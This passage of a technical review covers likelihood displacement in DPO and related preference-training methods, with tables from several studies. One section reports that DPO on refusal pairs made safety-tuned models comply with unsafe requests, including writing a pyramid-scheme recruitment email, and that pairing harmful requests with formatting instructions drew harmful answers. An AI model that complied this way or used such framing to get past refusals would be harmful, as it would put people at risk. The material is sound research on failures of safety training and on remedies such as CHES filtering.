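When answers are one word long, a researcher can see the model's whole probability distribution over answers, including which words gained probability. Razin and colleagues asked models whether they would say various statements, some of which expressed the view that the ends justify the means. They first fine-tuned each model briefly to answer those statements with words such as "No" or "Never" and the others with words such as "Yes" or "Sure". Then they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt and repeated this with ten different prompts, discarding any run in which the loss rose at any step. When the preferred word was "No", a shift towards "Yes" made the model endorse the view it was being trained to reject.

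The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. It also lists some of the tokens that gained the most probability since the start of training. Each gain is averaged over the runs in which that token was among the top three gainers, with the number of those runs in brackets. A space inside the quotation marks is part of the token.

| Model and preference | Largest fall | Gains after 5 steps | Gains after 100 steps |
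|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "Yes" +0.53 (10 of 10) | " yes" +0.69 (10 of 10), "yes" +0.26 (10 of 10) |
| Llama-3-8B, "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Sure" +0.79 (4 of 5), "Perhaps" +0.34 (1 of 5), "Never" +0.15 (1 of 5) | "Sure" +0.86 (5 of 5) |
| OLMo-1B, "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" +0.40 (8 of 8), " yes" +0.30 (4 of 8), " Yes" +0.18 (5 of 8) | " No" +0.44 (8 of 8), " no" +0.40 (8 of 8) |
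| Gemma-2B, "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "No" +0.82 (10 of 10), "Yeah" +0.13 (1 of 10), "yes" +0.004 (2 of 10) | "No" +0.84 (10 of 10) |

The size of a fall in probability is a poor guide to its harm. The largest fall was the most harmless, because Llama-3-8B's "Yes" lost nearly all its probability to other spellings of the same word, which would matter only to a program that accepts nothing but "Yes". Gemma-2B's "No" had the smallest fall, but the wrong answers "yes" and "Yeah" were among the first to gain probability. Wrong answers in Gemma-2B gained very little, however.

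OLMo-1B's shift was more serious. After five steps of learning to prefer "No" to "Never", the three spellings of "yes" had gained a combined probability of about 0.66, averaged over the eight runs. By step 25 they were no longer among the top gainers, and " no" had gained 0.90. Someone who inspected only the final model would have seen a harmless change of spelling and missed that stopping after five steps would have left a model that often answered "Yes".

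The gains in the table count from the start of training, but a fall can begin at any step. In Gemma-2B, "No" finished 0.84 above its starting point, so its fall from 0.65 to 0.44 was temporary. Razin and colleagues' formal definition of displacement compares the model before and after training, so this dip wouldn't count. Because the intervals differ, the probability that "Yes" gained in OLMo-1B by step 5 may not be the probability that "No" lost in its fall to 0.01.

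The contrast was even sharper in models that skipped the initial fine-tuning. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to almost zero at one point, and that of " certain" was up by 0.93 at step 25. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell by only 0.10, from 0.46 to 0.36, but that of "Yes" was up by 0.40 after five steps in seven of the ten runs, so most of that gain must have come from other tokens.

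DPO pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which helps to explain why unrelated or opposite words can gain probability. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, this difference had a component of length 0.16 along the unembedding of "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it. The push was therefore mostly unrelated to "No" and could favour any token whose unembedding aligned with the perpendicular component.

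### Refusing unsafe requests

Razin and colleagues found the same kind of shift in safety training. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 450 unsafe prompts. After removing 15 that lacked suitable human-labelled answers, they trained on 85 per cent of the rest, about 370 prompts, and tested on the others.

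The model under training wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model classified each as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal always beat a non-refusal. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model picked the winner, though picking the winner at random gave similar results. Both responses were refusals in over 70 per cent of the pairs, so most of the data taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much as the one-word experiment taught it to prefer "No" to "Never".

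One epoch of DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Before training, it gave two short refusals that differed only in wording. After being trained to prefer one refusal over the other, it wrote the email.

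When Razin and colleagues trained the models only on pairs of two refusals, the refusal rates fell as they had on the full dataset. Preferences between refusals were therefore enough to make the models comply, without any pairs of two non-refusals, in which even the preferred response complies with the request. The pattern also appeared with IPO, a relative of DPO that limits how far the margin can grow.

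The training was quite aggressive. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and chose the largest that still reduced the loss over the epoch, which was 50 times the rate in the one-word experiments. A lower rate might have done less damage. They also don't claim that DPO always has this effect. Developers have used it successfully to improve general instruction following, which suggests to Razin and colleagues that displacement is often benign in that setting.

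The work appeared at ICLR 2025, but no replication of its refusal result on larger or newer models had turned up by October 2026. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite the Gemma example to motivate their own training method, which they test on newer models including Qwen3 and Gemma-3. *Suan* (2026), on preference training for safety, still describes the displacement of preferred responses as a structural defect in the gradients of existing methods.

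Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* provides related evidence from a newer model, OLMo 2 7B. Goodfire, an interpretability company, took 120 prompts from real chats, each combining a harmful request with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. It sampled 100 responses to each prompt and had GPT-5-mini score them. The model gave harmful answers far more often after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone, and the gap was not specific to the 7B model. Without the formatting instruction, both versions refused. This could be another case of displacement, but the preference data may also have directly rewarded the model for following formatting instructions.

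### The CHES score

Counting refusals after training reveals the damage only once it has happened. To find the responsible pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived a score from their analysis of hidden embeddings, the centred hidden embedding similarity or CHES score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

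$$\text{CHES} = H^+\cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

The score replaces every coefficient in the theorem for long responses with 1. This is crude, since on average only about 69 per cent of the coefficients were positive, but scoring every pair then takes only a single pass of the data through the model.

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The score is positive when the rejected response's embeddings align with $H^+$ more strongly than the preferred response's do. Identical responses score zero, and Yang and colleagues found such a pair in UltraFeedback, where both responses are "Female." That prediction is right because the upward and downward halves of the update cancel, so training on the pair changes nothing.

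The score also depends on length. Suppose every hidden embedding is the same unit vector. A preferred response of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 20 then score $10\times 20 - 10^2 = 100$. Swapping the labels gives $20\times 10 - 20^2 = -200$. Real embeddings are less uniform, but over 99 per cent of their dot products were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so pairs whose rejected response is longer than the preferred one tend to score high. In one high-scoring pair for Gemma-2B, the preferred response, about braiding hair, had 268 tokens and the rejected one had 564. In a low-scoring pair for Llama-3-8B, the preferred response was a crab soup recipe of 508 tokens and the rejected one had 16.

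To remove this bias, Razin and colleagues replace the sums with averages. If $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the mean hidden embeddings of the two responses, the length-normalised score is

$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = \bar h^+\cdot\bar h^- - \|\bar h^+\|^2 = \bar h^+\cdot(\bar h^- - \bar h^+)$$

In the extreme case above, it is zero whichever response is longer.

They tested the original score on two sets of general instructions, 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 9,691 human comparisons from AlpacaFarm. For each model, they ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from the bottom, the top and three points in between, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always showed more displacement. Preferred responses lost a lot of probability in the highest-scoring group and gained some in the lowest. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, and when they used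 IPO instead of DPO.

Edit distance failed this test, and so did the dot product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. The successful score was the one without length correction, so response length may explain part of its success.

### Filtering the refusal data

The length-normalised score mostly matched intuition on the refusal data. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs, and trained the models on those.

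They compared this filtering with two other remedies. One adds a supervised term to the DPO loss that directly rewards the model for making preferred responses more likely. The other replaces the models' own responses with human-labelled responses from various other models, so that every pair contains a refusal and a non-refusal. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of each dataset's preferred responses.

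| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all self-generated pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | drops sharply |
| The same with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | doesn't drop |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | doesn't drop |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5 per cent | −45.7 | −27.7 | rises more than with the supervised term |

Filtering made the models refuse more often, although the preferred refusals still lost much of their probability. In Gemma-2B-IT, their log-probability fell by more than three quarters as much as in the run that damaged the model. The lost probability likely moved to other refusals. A low-scoring pair usually contrasts a refusal with a compliant answer, so the model can learn to refuse even if the exact wording of the preferred refusal becomes less likely.

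This is stronger evidence than the one-word experiments that the size of a fall in probability does not determine how much harm it does, because the responses are realistic and the refusal rates measure the outcome directly. It also means the supervised term can restore the probability of the preferred responses without producing the best behaviour.

The comparison with human-labelled data is less clean, because those runs also used a learning rate five times lower. Filtering gave similar results when it kept up to 15 per cent of the pairs, but the refusal rate dropped again when it kept more.

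CHES predicts displacement but not whether it is harmful. Its formula contains only the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can't measure the quality of a third response that might gain probability. It was useful for the refusal data because responses there fall into two types, and pairs of the same type are more similar and less informative about refusing. In general instruction data, a high-scoring pair may move probability from one good answer to another.

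Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves general instruction following. Chen and colleagues object that filtering throws away pairs that may still contain useful comparisons. A pair of refusals, for instance, could teach a model to decline politely and explain why.

### Measuring the destination

For one-word answers, a developer can list the tokens that gained probability and add up the gains of those with the same meaning, as with the spellings of "yes" above. The same method works for the first token of a long response if that token shows what kind of response will follow. In the pyramid-scheme example, both refusals began with "I" and the email began with "Subject", so a shift in probability from one of these tokens to the other would have been an early warning.

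Later tokens are harder to use because their probabilities depend on the text before them, which the model may no longer write after training. There are also far too many possible long responses to list. Developers can track a selection of fixed responses, but the probability may go to responses they didn't include. This must have happened in Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, where every tracked response lost probability.

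Yang and colleagues measured the log-probability of fixed responses to prompts that the model had not trained on. After DPO, Llama-3-8B's average for preferred responses fell on these prompts too, which they say could harm the model's ability to generalise. The drop shows that displacement extends beyond the training pairs, but it alone doesn't show that the model's answers got worse, since likelihood also fell in the filtered refusal runs while behaviour improved.

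Sampling new responses from the model and judging them gives a direct estimate of $\Delta Q$. For refusals, $q$ is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, so $\Delta Q$ is the change in the refusal rate. Averaged over the training prompts, it was −0.41 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The estimate depends on the judge's accuracy and has sampling error. With one response to each of 370 prompts, a refusal rate of one third has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of 41 points is far too large to be chance. With the roughly 65 held-back prompts, the standard error is about 6 points.

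Detecting rare failures takes many more samples. If a harmful response appears once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 100 samples will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. The choice of prompts can matter even more. Goodfire found harmful answers when requests included formatting instructions, and a test with only the plain requests would have missed them.

Skipping the sampling and checking whether the correct answer has become more likely takes less compute, but it can give the wrong result. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate unlearning in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had learned to solve mathematics problems through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. They tried to remove its ability to solve 150 problems in geometry, number theory, and counting and probability by training it to give the solutions lower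 probability. They updated only selected attention weights in one version and all the weights in another.

| | Selected weights | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved correctly, out of 150 | 45 → 37 | 45 → 22 |
| Change in log-probability per token of the full solution | −0.012 | −0.143 |
| Change in log-probability per token of the final answer | +0.078 | +0.975 |

The model solved fewer problems in both versions, yet the correct final answers became more likely. When all weights were updated, a typical token of the correct answer became about 2.7 times as likely. Updating the selected weights turned eight correct answers into wrong ones, and in all eight cases the full solution had become less likely while the correct final answer had not.

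A likely reason is that the probability of a final answer depends on the working before it. Scoring programs normally supply the correct working and measure how likely the answer is to follow, but in use the model has to write the working itself. Suppose it originally writes correct working with probability 0.5 and then gives the correct answer with probability 0.8. Ignoring lucky guesses, it solves 40 per cent of problems. If training changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.95, the measured probability of the correct answer rises, but the model solves only 28.5 per cent of problems.

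Averages over fixed text can also hide changes that cancel out. Zhou and colleagues found that the earlier GRPO stage lowered the mean log-probability of tokens by only 0.0002, although about 40 per cent of the tokens gained probability and most of the rest presumably lost some.

Unlike preference training, the unlearning runs did not push up the probability of a better response, so the size of the mismatch may be different in preference training. The same measurement problem affects any test that scores a fixed answer after text that the trained model would no longer write. A developer can detect it by letting the model write its own solutions and checking the final answers.

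## When does lowering a model's confidence improve it?

Lowering the probability of wrong answers can improve a model even when training never rewards correct answers. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check every final answer and researchers can train on the correct and incorrect answers separately.

### Training only on mistakes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, started from a reward of +1 for a response with the right final answer and −1 for any other. They split the training into positive sample reinforcement, which uses only the correct responses and raises their probability, and negative sample reinforcement, which uses only the wrong ones and lowers theirs. The model being trained writes all the responses, so the data are on-policy.

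In negative sample reinforcement, the model writes eight solutions to each problem, a checker marks them, and the program discards the correct ones. For every token in the remaining solutions, the update lowers that token's logit and raises the logits of the alternatives. If $y$ is the sampled token and $v$ is any other token, the logits move in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y \propto -\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto \pi_y\,\pi_v$$

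The extra factor $\pi_y$, which was absent from the earlier four-token example, appears because this loss uses the probability instead of its logarithm. In the runs, the loss divides by the probability under the policy that wrote the sample, which cancels the factor when the sample comes from the current policy.

When the model is almost certain of a token, training barely changes that token's probability, because $1-\pi_y$ is close to zero. This protects the ordinary grammar and routine steps that failed solutions also contain. The alternative tokens are boosted in proportion to their current probability, so the most likely alternative gains most. Training on a problem stops once the model no longer produces wrong samples for it.

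Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset and tested it on the MATH test set and problems from two competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. They sampled 256 solutions to each test problem and calculated pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
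|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct samples only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, correct samples weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With one attempt, the model trained only on its mistakes came within a point of GRPO on all three tests. With 256 attempts, it did at least as well as it had before training, whereas the model trained only on correct samples did worse than before.

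Accuracy on one attempt can rise while accuracy on many attempts falls. Suppose a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. Its average pass@1 is 15.5 per cent and its average pass@256 is about 96 per cent, because 256 attempts will usually include at least one success on the second problem. If training changes the rates to 90 per cent and zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent but pass@256 falls to 50 per cent. Most users would notice only the improvement, although the model can no longer solve the second problem.

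At 256 attempts on AIME, the negative-only model's lead over the untrained one amounts to only two of the competition's 30 problems. The table is stronger evidence that negative samples preserved rare solutions than that they added new ones.

Zhu and colleagues got more striking results with Qwen3-4B, which they trained and tested with its long-reasoning "thinking" mode switched off. Training on negative samples alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 per cent, compared with 93.9 for GRPO and 94.5 for the original model in thinking mode. Training on positive samples alone brought no improvement, and it made the model worse on MATH and AMC23 when the model was given many attempts at each problem. The model evidently had the ability already, and penalising its usual short answers was enough to bring it out.

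All these scores count correct answers to mathematics problems, so they wouldn't show a loss of factual knowledge or writing ability. Both models belong to the Qwen family, which is strong at mathematics even before this training. The GRPO runs also had a small KL penalty that the single-sign runs lacked, so the sign of the samples wasn't the only difference between them. Negative-only training helped at first, but performance declined noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps. The version in the table's last row, which keeps a tenth of the positive signal, didn't have this problem.

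### When the next most likely answer is also wrong

If the probability freed by a penalty goes mainly to answers that already had high probability, the benefit of the penalty should depend on whether those answers are correct. A softmax over four answers to the question "What is 7 × 8?" shows both outcomes. Training penalises the wrong answer 54 in two models, with a gradient step of size 1 on its log-probability. The first model favours the correct answer, 56, and the second favours another wrong answer, 63.

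| Answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 54 (penalised) | 0.20 → 0.06 | 0.20 → 0.06 |
| 56 (correct) | 0.60 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| 63 (wrong) | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.60 → 0.78 |
| All others | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

The penalty corrects the first model's answer. In the second model, it removes one error but strengthens a worse one and makes the right answer less likely, which is another example of the squeezing effect.

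On-policy training partly remedies this, because the second model would also write 63, three times as often as 54, and the checker would penalise that too. A step of the same size against 63 lowers its probability from 0.60 to 0.46 and raises that of 56 from 0.15 to 0.20. For a small step, a penalty raises every alternative whenever the penalised token holds at least half of the probability. Training on a model's own samples therefore penalises its dominant error most often, which is where penalties help most.

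A fixed dataset may list 54 as the rejected answer and never mention 63, which is also wrong. Repeated penalties on 54 then keep shifting probability to 63, unless something else in training raises the probability of the correct answer, 56. A faulty checker that accepts 63 has the same effect in on-policy training.

A stronger statement follows from the definitions. The probabilities of all right and wrong responses to a prompt sum to one, so lowering the total for wrong responses is the same as raising the total for right ones. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}}$ is minus the total probability of right responses and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}}$ is the total probability of wrong ones, as Zhu and colleagues define them, then

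$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = 1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}}$$

and the two gradients are identical. With unlimited samples and tiny steps, training only on mistakes and training only on successes would be the same procedure, and both would raise the probability of a right answer, averaged over the training prompts.

The large differences in the results must therefore come from the approximations in real training, which include using only a few samples per prompt, finite steps, clipping and averaging over tokens. The small number of samples probably matters most. When a positive update raises the probability of the one correct solution in the sample, it takes probability from everything else, including correct solutions outside the sample. A negative update lowers the probability of the sampled errors and spreads it over other outputs, including correct solutions.

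This fits the entropy measurements, where higher entropy means a model spreads its probability more evenly. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on positive samples, its entropy on test problems fell quickly, but it stayed close to its original level when the model was trained on negative ones.

The same algebra shows why a model can't learn much that is new from penalties. In the exact version, if there is only one right answer, its logit rises in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability. This factor is 0.13 when $p$ is 0.15 and 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001, so penalties barely raise the logit of a right answer that the model almost never gives. Zhu and colleagues likewise describe negative reinforcement as refining existing knowledge.

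### Models that negative samples damage

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a harder mathematics dataset with three models. They used DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, for training on both kinds of sample.

| Model | Correct samples only | Wrong samples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialised in mathematics | improves | improves | improves most |
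| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model | guesses answers without working | fluctuates, then writes garbled text | improves |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already fine-tuned on reasoning | gets worse | gets worse | improves |

Training on negative samples alone only matched DAPO at 32 attempts, even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues had also used. Tang and colleagues conclude that the earlier result holds for certain models. Training length may also explain part of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps, each made up of smaller updates, and Zhu and colleagues had seen a decline in long runs.

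Penalties can damage a model without promoting any particular wrong answer, as happened with Qwen3-8B-Base. Tang and colleagues attribute its garbled text to a steady shift of probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. Each unlikely token gains very little probability, but a long solution has many positions where one could appear. If the chance of a nonsense token rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent at each position, the share of 2,000-token solutions with no nonsense tokens falls from 82 to 14 per cent. Even a small positive signal for complete, readable solutions would work against this drift, which may be why the mixed runs stayed stable.

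Entropy rose when Tang and colleagues strengthened the penalty on the most probable tokens of wrong responses and fell when they strengthened it on the least probable ones, which is consistent with the earlier four-token example.

Negative samples are still needed. On the distilled DeepSeek model, where training on either kind of sample alone did harm, the negative-only version still scored higher than the positive-only version on held-out competition problems, although its reward on the training problems was lower. Tang and colleagues then varied the weights of the two kinds of sample on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best held-out accuracy when positive samples counted half as much as negative ones. Heavier negative weights slowed learning and widened the gap between the token probabilities computed by the training software and those computed by the separate software that generates the samples.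 This gap can make training unstable.

Tang and colleagues tested for effects outside mathematics only when comparing complete methods. Zhu and colleagues' weighted version beat DAPO on all three models, by 1.2 to 1.6 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 0.7 to 1.4 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. These margins are about as large as the reported variation between evaluations, and Tang and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint by its average score on the same benchmarks. The results show no sign that emphasising mistakes in mathematics harms performance in science or programming, but they don't cover the negative-only runs, where damage was more likely.

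### What the negative half of DPO contributes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, measured what DPO's upward and downward pushes each contribute at different points in training. They first ran the training to the end and recorded the answers that the finished model gave to a set of questions. Then they returned to earlier checkpoints and asked whether each part of the loss moved the model towards those final answers. The measure is a dot product of gradients,

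$$\mathcal{G} = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}$$

where $y'$ is a final answer to question $x'$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the part of the loss under study. When $\mathcal{G}$ is positive, a small step on that part makes the final answers more likely.

One experiment trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and used questions from a separate dataset about helpfulness. Early in training, the gradient that makes preferred responses more likely moved the model towards its final answers, while the gradient that makes rejected responses less likely worked against this. At about step 3,500, the gradient on rejected responses also began to move the model towards its final answers. After about step 5,500, the gradient on preferred responses moved it away from them. The two gradients stayed at a similar size throughout, so the change came from their directions.

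Wang and colleagues suggest that the model begins to overfit the preferred responses, while pushing down the rejected responses shifts their probability to other responses that the model is likely to give. This would be the same redistribution as in the mathematics experiments, and the preferred responses would no longer be the best available answers. It remains a hypothesis because $\mathcal{G}$ measures movement towards the answers the model ended up giving, regardless of their quality.

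Wang and colleagues removed one push at a time and compared win rates to measure quality. Removing the downward push during the first 3,000 steps made the model worse or its training unstable, even though this push had been working against the final answers. Removing the upward push after step 6,000 had the same effect. In both periods, the push that seemed to hinder training was restraining the other.

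They also tried emphasising the push up early in training and the push down later. This often improved either the best or the final win rate, but in two of the three schedules shown, the win rate ended with a marked decline once the push down dominated. As in Tang and colleagues' experiments, penalties improved the model only while some positive signal kept it from collapsing. However, the win rate covered only helpfulness questions, so it would not show whether the model had lost factual knowledge.

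Negative samples play a different role in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method from which GRPO descends, according to the same analysis. PPO trains on fresh samples and uses a second network to judge individual tokens. In PPO, the push up moved the model towards its final answers throughout, while the push down kept offsetting that movement, which Wang and colleagues interpret as exploration.

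### When keeping preferred responses likely costs something

Training shouldn't aim to make a dataset's preferred responses as likely as possible if the model could give better answers. As evidence for this, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that higher probabilities for preferred responses, and larger margins over rejected ones, did not reliably improve models and sometimes made them worse. Models with higher probabilities recalled facts better, while slightly lower probabilities went with more varied output and better performance on new prompts, though too much variety was also harmful.

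Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, tested this trade-off by building a training method that prevents the loss of probability. It is called DPO-PG, for "projected gradient". With $g_+$ and $g_-$ again standing for the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities, the parameters move by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\left(g_+ - \frac{\max(0,\ g_+\cdot g_-)}{\|g_-\|^2}\,g_-\right)$$

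The method raises the probability of the preferred response and removes from that update any component that would also raise the probability of the rejected one. If the two responses' gradients overlap, a small step leaves the rejected response's probability unchanged. If the gradients point in opposing directions, that probability falls. The preferred response becomes more probable unless the gradients are exactly parallel, so the margin between the two responses grows without displacement.

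Won and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B on two sets of general instructions, Magpie-Pro and Magpie-G27. They evaluated open-ended answers with Arena-Hard, which gives a win rate on difficult requests, and WildBench, which gives a rating on the Elo scale used in chess. The DPO columns show the range over four values of $\beta$.

| Model and data | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, DPO-PG | WildBench, DPO | WildBench, DPO-PG |
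|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Magpie-Pro | 18.5–23.4 | 19.6 | 1142–1147 | 1130 |
| Mistral, Magpie-G27 | 25.4–30.0 | 24.0 | 1137–1149 | 1130 |
| Gemma, Magpie-Pro | 33.8–36.7 | 24.9 | 1167–1174 | 1152 |
| Gemma, Magpie-G27 | 32.1–40.8 | 31.2 | 1169–1177 | 1152 |

Preferred responses lost probability in every DPO run, yet DPO usually gave the better open-ended answers. The difference is clearest for Gemma on Magpie-Pro, where every DPO run scored at least 8.9 points higher than DPO-PG on Arena-Hard. For Mistral on the same data, DPO-PG's score fell within the range of the DPO runs. The WildBench gaps all favour DPO, but in each row even the best DPO run's 95 per cent confidence interval overlaps DPO-PG's.

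On eight question-answering benchmarks the order was reversed, and DPO-PG did better. Won and colleagues report this as a mean reciprocal rank, an average of one divided by a rank, which shows the order but not how many more questions the model answered correctly. "Factual accuracy" describes the improvement only loosely. The paper calls the benchmarks knowledge-intensive, but they include school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text (HellaSwag), as well as tests of academic subjects (MMLU).

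They explain this by how widely an update spreads increases in probability across responses. They divide each response's new probability by its old one and rescale the ratios to sum to one. They argue that the entropy of the result, called the differential information distribution, is high when training smooths a model's distribution and low when training sharpens it. Preferences about open-ended answers combine many criteria, so learning them should smooth the distribution and lower the probability of its most likely responses, which often include the preferred ones. Sharpening should help on questions with one correct answer.

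This is plausible, but the link to entropy is an informal argument and fails in small cases. Suppose a reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.64 nats. Sharpening them to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and smoothing them to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 both give a differential information distribution with an entropy of about 1.02 nats. Won and colleagues are considering a very large space in which most responses are meaningless and have almost no probability, and the argument may work better there. Their results are mixed. For Mistral on Magpie-G27, DPO-PG had the lowest estimated entropy and the lowest win rate, but among the DPO runs, the one with the highest entropy, 651 nats, had the lowest win rate.

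Both methods used the same models and data, so the change of method probably caused most of the larger differences in score. It is much less certain that the preferred responses' probability was the cause, because DPO-PG also drops the reference model, the weight that shrinks as the ranking becomes secure, and any deliberate push down on rejected responses. Any of these changes could affect open-ended answers, and the mathematics experiments give a specific reason to suspect the lack of a push down on rejected responses. A cleaner experiment would keep all three components, match the final margins, and vary only the strength of an added term that supports the preferred response.

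Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments came closer to that design because they added a supervised term to an otherwise unchanged DPO loss. Filtering the training pairs improved the refusal rate more than adding this term, which was meant to keep the preferred wording likely.

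## Which tokens of a rejected response should lose probability?

Most preference training evaluates a response as a whole, although a wrong response often consists mainly of correct steps. Suppose a model answers "What is 12 × 15?" with "12 × 15 = 120 + 60 = 190". The split into 120 and 60 is correct, and only the last number is wrong, because it should be 180. DPO and GRPO still penalize every token in the response.

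Correcting the answer requires a much smaller change. If the probability of "190" falls from 0.20 to 0.02, the whole wrong response becomes ten times less likely, while the tokens in the working keep their probabilities.

The penalty lowers a token's logit more when the token is less probable. A unit step against the token's log-probability lowers its logit by 1 minus its probability, as this table shows with invented probabilities.

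| Token | Correct? | Probability | Change in its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | yes | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| + | yes | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 60 | yes | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| = | yes | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 190 | no | 0.20 | −0.80 |

The probabilities of the near-certain steps barely change, but "120" is penalized three quarters as much as "190", even though it began a valid method. This happens because the model was uncertain which method to use: it could also have started with 150 (for 150 + 30) or written 180 immediately.

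Other samples can offset the penalty. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so if all eight responses begin with the same tokens and the loss weights all tokens equally, the updates to those tokens' probabilities cancel. With very many samples, "120" would lose probability only if the model succeeded less often after writing it than after writing the alternatives.

Groups of eight responses are too small to guarantee that the pushes on a token offset each other. Suppose two of the eight responses are right, and "120" opens one right response and four wrong ones. The pushes on "120" add up to 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about −0.6, and this net penalty may be due to chance. The offsetting also requires identical contexts. If the correct response words its working differently, a penalty on "120" in the wrong response can lower the probability of "120" in the correct one through the shared parameters,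 much as DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses.

### GRPO as preference optimization between groups

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, show that GRPO has much the same structure as DPO when every reward is 1 or 0. Let $p$ be the share of right responses in the group. The mean reward is then $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so there are only two possible advantages:

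$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If the samples come from the current policy, clipping has no effect yet. Leaving out the normalisation for length, the update moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\,\sum_{i=1}^{N^+}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x)\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\,\sum_{j=1}^{N^-}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j^-\mid x)$$

where $N^+$ and $N^-$ are the numbers of right responses $y_i^+$ and wrong responses $y_j^-$. GRPO thus replaces the preferred and rejected gradients in DPO's update, $g_+ - g_-$, with weighted sums over a group, and these can become entangled in the same way.

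The weights depend on how often the model succeeds. If four of eight responses are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If seven are right, each of those gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. When the model usually solves a question, a wrong response may well be a near miss that shares most of its steps with the right ones, yet it gets the heaviest penalty.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

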